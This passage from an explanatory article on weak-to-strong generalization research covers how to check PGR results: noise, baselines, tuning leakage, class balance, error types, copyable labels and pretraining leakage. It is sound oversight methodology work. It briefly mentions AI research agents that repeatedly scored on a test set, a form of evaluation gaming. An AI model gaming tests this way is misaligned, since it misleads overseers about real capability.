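A student trained with one of these techniques can beat a naive student by luck, or because the test happened to suit the technique. Noise and a missing baseline are the easiest explanations to rule out, since most of the necessary scores already exist by the end of an experiment. Checking the supervisor's errors and pretraining leakage requires new training runs, so it can wait until the first two explanations have been ruled out.

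### Noise

When the gap between supervisor and ceiling is narrow, small errors in accuracy cause large errors in PGR. In one published run of OpenAI's released code, GPT-2 supervised GPT-2 Medium. The supervisor scored 0.650, the student 0.655 and the ceiling 0.699, so the PGR is 0.005/0.049, or 0.10. The table shows how the PGR would change if one of these scores were one percentage point lower or higher.

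| Score that changes | One point lower | One point higher |
|---|---|---|
| Student | −0.10 | 0.31 |
| Supervisor | 0.25 | −0.13 |
| Ceiling | 0.13 | 0.08 |

With a gap of 5 points between the weak supervisor and the strong ceiling, a one-point change in the student's score changes the PGR by 0.20, which is twice the size of the result. With a gap of 30 points, the same change would move the PGR by only 0.03.

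The same run also included a second GPT-2 trained on the first one's labels, which scored 0.652. This student was no larger than its supervisor but scored 0.002 higher, compared with a gain of 0.005 for the larger student. A same-size control takes little compute and shows how large a gain can appear without a stronger student.

The number of test questions also limits precision. If two models answer the same $n$ questions, and exactly one of them is right on a fraction $d$ of those questions, the standard error of the difference between their accuracies is about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With $d = 0.15$ and 1,000 questions, that is 1.2 points, or 0.25 in PGR if the gap is as narrow as in the GPT-2 run. Reducing the standard error in PGR to 0.10 would take about 6,200 questions.

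More questions don't help with variation between training runs, which requires several random seeds. Each seed should retrain the supervisor as well, because students that learn from the same weak labels share the same luck. When two techniques use the same supervisor and ceiling, the difference between their PGRs is

$$\text{PGR}_A - \text{PGR}_B = \frac{\text{student}_A - \text{student}_B}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}.$$

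When two students share the same supervisor and ceiling, errors in the supervisor's and ceiling's scores only stretch or shrink the difference in performance gap recovered (PGR), so it is best to test the raw difference in the students' accuracy, paired by seed and dataset, and to report the accuracies beside the PGR.

Narrow gaps can also distort the average PGR across datasets. Suppose a student recovers 15 points of a 30-point gap on one dataset, but by chance scores 2 points below its supervisor on another, where the gap is 1 point. The PGRs are 0.5 and −2, with a mean of −0.75. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023), which uses the same ratio in a related test, describes it as "noisy and heavy tailed" and averages the scores before dividing. In this example, that gives 13/31, or 0.42. OpenAI takes the median across datasets, which also limits the influence of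 extreme values.

A paired test across datasets can then check whether the gain is likely to appear on a new one. Winning on most datasets is not always enough for significance. EleutherAI found 16 wins out of 21, but two of its tests did not reach significance.

### Baselines

A student can outscore its supervisor and still do no better than the strong model would have done with a simple prompt, either zero-shot (a task description without examples) or few-shot (a description with a few labelled examples).

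Burns and colleagues found that prompting the largest students with five weakly labelled examples worked at least as well as naive finetuning, so much of what naive finetuning achieved there was available without any training. Finetuning with the confidence loss still generally did better than prompting.

The zero-shot score matters most on tasks that were covered in pretraining, such as chess, where some finetuned students did worse than the same model before finetuning. It helps to draw several sets of examples for few-shot prompts, since five labels from a weak supervisor may by chance be unusually accurate or inaccurate.

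Another baseline is the strong model finetuned directly on the true labels that trained the supervisor, if those labels are available. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) makes this comparison with the outperforming ratio (OPR), which divides the directly finetuned model's excess risk by the weakly supervised student's. Excess risk is the error a model makes beyond the unavoidable minimum. A ratio below 1 favours direct finetuning. If the directly finetuned model has an excess risk of 12% and the student 15%, the ratio is 12/15, or 0.8. The compute used to train the student was then wasted, even if its PGR is high.

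This comparison is decisive for someone who wants to save on labelling, but it matters less when the experiment is meant to model superhuman AI, because the true labels would not exist in that case.

### Tuning

Choosing settings by their score on the true labels makes a technique look better than it would be in practice, as OpenAI's early-stopping comparison showed. It can also make the worse of two techniques score higher if that technique gets more tuning.

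EleutherAI's division of the data guards against this.

- **Supervisor's training set:** true labels, used only to train the weak supervisor.
- **Student's training set:** weak labels.
- **Validation set:** weak labels, used to decide when to stop training the student.
- **Test set:** true labels, used only for the final scores.

Some settings, such as the final weight of the confidence loss, are hard to choose well using weak labels. Researchers can choose them on separate tasks with known answers and leave the test tasks untouched until the settings are fixed. Repeatedly scoring on the test set is a form of tuning, as it was for the AI research agents that could submit answers without limit.

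Confirming that the student improved on its supervisor requires true labels, however much unlabelled data is available. *Accuracy Is Not Value* proves this with an example in which two versions of the truth share the same inputs, supervisor labels and student predictions, so an experimenter without true labels cannot tell them apart. The student's squared error is higher than the supervisor's in one version (4.25 against 3.25) and lower in the other (8.25 against 11.25). Any procedure that uses no true labels to decide whether the student improved will therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of the two versions.

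The proof covers students whose predictions depend linearly on their training labels, such as a linear classifier with fixed settings, and does not extend directly to full finetuning. But its remedy is practical, because a modest number of trusted labels can be enough to check whether a gain is real. EleutherAI also concludes that weak-to-strong training needs a validation set more reliable than ordinary human supervision.

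Those labels go furthest on the examples where two students disagree. On a yes-or-no task, exactly one student is right in each of these cases, while the examples on which they agree cannot affect the difference. If the students disagree on a share $d$ of examples and the new one is right in a share $q$ of the disagreements, its gain in accuracy is

$$d\,(2q-1).$$

With $d = 0.15$ and $q = 0.6$, the gain is 3 points. If an expert labelled 100 randomly chosen disagreements, we would expect the new student to be right on about 60. If the two were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur only about 3% of the time.

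### Class balance

On OpenAI's balanced datasets, the median threshold gave the confidence loss a correct fact about the true labels that naive finetuning did not receive.

A simple control is to apply the same balance assumption to the naive student by setting its decision threshold, after training, to the median of its predictions on held-out examples. The student then also answers "yes" half the time, and its accuracy can be recalculated. If the confidence loss no longer does better, its lead came from the balance assumption. Comparing ROC AUC as well as accuracy helps too, because a gain in accuracy alone suggests that the threshold improved but the ranking of examples did not.

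The next step is to test on data where the assumption of equal classes is false. If the true share of "yes" answers is $\pi$, a median threshold gives even a perfect student the wrong hardened prediction on a share $|0.5 - \pi|$ of examples. That is 10% when $\pi$ is 0.4 and 40% when $\pi$ is 0.1. One can drop examples of one class to make one dataset with 20% "yes" answers and another with 80%, then train on each with the median threshold and with a threshold estimated from the weak labels. Only the estimated threshold would be usable on a task where the true share is unknown.

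Testing both directions matters because imbalance does not always have the expected effect. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested methods that draw answers out of a model without task labels. On maths problems, two of these methods got worse when every solution in the training set was correct, but did as well as usual or better when every solution was incorrect.

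They also trained the methods to separate safe from malicious computer commands. When at least 99% of the training commands were safe, no method that learned from those commands exceeded a ROC AUC of 0.75. A classifier trained on a simple, unrelated set of true and false statements reached 0.87 with Llama 3.1 70B, because the imbalance did not affect its training data.

Canavan and colleagues did not test weak-to-strong training, so these numbers don't measure what would happen to the confidence loss. They note that the loss resembles some of the methods they did test, which also reward confident predictions.

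### Errors of different kinds

A technique that copes with one supervisor's mistakes may fail with another's, even if the two supervisors are equally accurate. To show this, Burns and colleagues made artificial weak labels. They started from the true labels and flipped enough of them to match a real supervisor's accuracy, choosing which to flip in five ways:

- at random
- the longest examples
- the shortest examples
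- the examples on which the strong ceiling was least confident
- the examples on which the strong ceiling was most confidently correct

PGR varied widely between these sets of labels. With random flips, students often kept improving throughout training. With flips on the longest examples, they learned the errors much faster than those of a real weak model. Labels from a real weak model fell in between.

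Random label errors are an especially easy test, so success against them alone is very weak evidence for a new technique. In a variant of its experiment with simple classifiers on science questions, the team added random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used only the first 300 features. A student with access to all the features recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. It removed the added noise but not the supervisor's own mistakes, which it could reproduce exactly.

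*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) studies another realistic pattern, in which both the supervisor and the unlabelled data carry a bias, such as one linked to a demographic group. It uses a simplified regression model to determine when the student can still improve on its supervisor.

Human supervisors will probably make most of their mistakes on hard examples, so an average score can hide failures on the examples that matter. In a related test, OpenAI finetuned models on correctly labelled but easy chess puzzles. The models improved on average, but on puzzles rated 2000 or higher, which are difficult for most players, they did about as well as without finetuning or slightly worse.

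Reporting accuracy by difficulty would show this. If a dataset has no difficulty ratings, one can use OpenAI's substitute, which ranks each example by the smallest model that gets it right, provided that every larger model does too.

**Similar mistakes.** A student has less to correct with if it already makes the same mistakes as its supervisor. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. For yes-or-no answers, without using the models' probabilities, their measure is

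$$k = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of examples on which the models agree and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected if their mistakes were independent. Models with accuracies of 60% and 80% should agree on $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.2 = 56\%$ of examples. If they actually agree on 66%, $k$ is 0.10/0.44, or 0.23.

Across 12 pairs of models and 15 datasets, students gained more where this overlap was smaller, with a correlation of −0.85. Much of that correlation reflects the difference in accuracy between supervisor and student. After accounting for this difference, the correlation was −0.35, which is still evidence that the kind of mistake matters.

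Goel and colleagues also found that widely used models make more similar mistakes as they become more capable. If that continues, experiments with small, old supervisors may overstate what stronger supervisors could achieve. Measuring the overlap in mistakes for each pair would at least show whether a gain depends on an unusually complementary supervisor.

### Labels that are easy to copy

In OpenAI's harshest test, every prompt included the supervisor's answer. The table gives average PGRs for the confidence loss and naive finetuning.

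| Technique | Original tasks | Supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Naive finetuning | about 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | about 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence loss's advantage nearly disappeared. The average gain that remains is smaller than its uncertainty, so it is compatible with no gain, although Burns and colleagues report that the loss produced real improvement on several tasks.

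This check is probably the most important one for anyone who hopes to apply these techniques to human supervision, because future models may easily predict a human rater's mistakes. The confidence loss could then reinforce those mistakes.

The test is deliberately extreme, because predicting a person's answer is harder than reading it in the prompt. Milder versions could state the supervisor's answer in only some prompts, or first train the student to predict the supervisor's answers on separate examples. Plotting PGR against how well the student can predict its supervisor would show whether a technique fails gradually or all at once.

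In more recent work on a related problem, Canavan and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B pairs of solutions to maths problems and added a character who agreed with one of the two, chosen at random. This lowered the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation on one solution usually changed accuracy by less than 5 points, and a change of tense by less than 2, so someone's opinion seems to affect the models more than superficial features do.

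In another test, the prompt asked whether political statements were factually correct. Nearly all the methods gave answers that matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy. These methods used no weak labels, so weak-to-strong training might do better. But a technique that strengthens the student's first answer relies on that answer addressing the question that was asked.

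### Pretraining leakage

A strong model may do well on a test because its pretraining text contained the answers or showed people solving very similar problems. Burns and colleagues think it highly likely that the GPT-4 family models were pretrained on questions much like those in SciQ, one of their science datasets. If so, the weak labels need to do little more than indicate which familiar task the model should perform.

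Such leakage can make all three techniques look better than they are. The confidence loss helps the student keep its own answers, which are better if it has seen similar questions. In bootstrapping, every model in the chain may have been trained on the same material, so each can correct its supervisor from memory. Generative finetuning can add more leakage through the replies it trains on. Leakage may help prompting even more than finetuning, so a strong prompting baseline does not prove that the ability would be easy to elicit without leakage.

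Burns and colleagues expect abilities that nobody has demonstrated in writing to be harder to elicit, which would make their results too optimistic.

A strong student might score well because it remembers correct answers from pretraining. "Weak-to-Strong Generalization" partly addresses this objection with an image experiment in which AlexNet supervised two DINO models. The DINO models had seen no correct classifications before they trained on 40,000 photographs labelled by AlexNet, so they can't have remembered the answers. The performance gap recovered (PGR) was 57.8% with DINO ResNet-50 and 41.5% with DINO ViT-B/8.

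The experiment shows that weak labels can elicit knowledge a model has never seen anyone use. It does not show how much leakage contributed to the language results, and it tested only naive training. A later ImageNet test by Jeon and colleagues partly addresses that second limit, because the confidence loss beat naive training there too. However, people are very good at recognising objects in photographs, and that task is very different from judging complicated code.

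*Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing superhuman ability, using a task on which pretrained models do much better than people. Five annotators labelled 48 examples for use in prompts and were right only 53.8% of the time. Prompting with these labels did not bring out the model's full ability, which is unsurprising because labels so close to chance carry almost no information about the task. A better test would finetune on human labels that are clearly informative but still much less accurate than the model's, with and without each technique.

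Pretraining matters, whether or not it leaks answers. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, students from the earliest pretraining checkpoints, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia-6.9B, failed to beat their supervisors. Students from later checkpoints beat theirs, and their accuracy eventually levelled off with further pretraining.

For Pythia on the harmlessness data, a linear probe's accuracy at predicting the true preferences from a checkpoint explained about 90% of the variation in student accuracy. This is partly expected, because the students were also linear classifiers on a frozen model, and both scores tend to rise as pretraining continues. The experiment also can't separate the effect of leaked answers from that of general learning, since a later checkpoint has more of both.

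A more direct check would be to search the pretraining text for each test question, then calculate PGR separately for questions with and without close matches. This is feasible for models with public training data, such as OLMo. If the training data is private, researchers can instead use questions written after the data's cutoff date.

It also helps to include a task that pretraining cannot have taught. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* has a good example, a set of paired poems in which the preferred poem is always the one that mentions the sun. A model asked only which poem is better cannot guess this rule, and the paper's label-free method failed on it. In weak-to-strong training, the student could learn the rule only from the supervisor's labels. If a technique helps on familiar tasks but lowers accuracy on the poems, its gain depends on the student already understanding the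 task.
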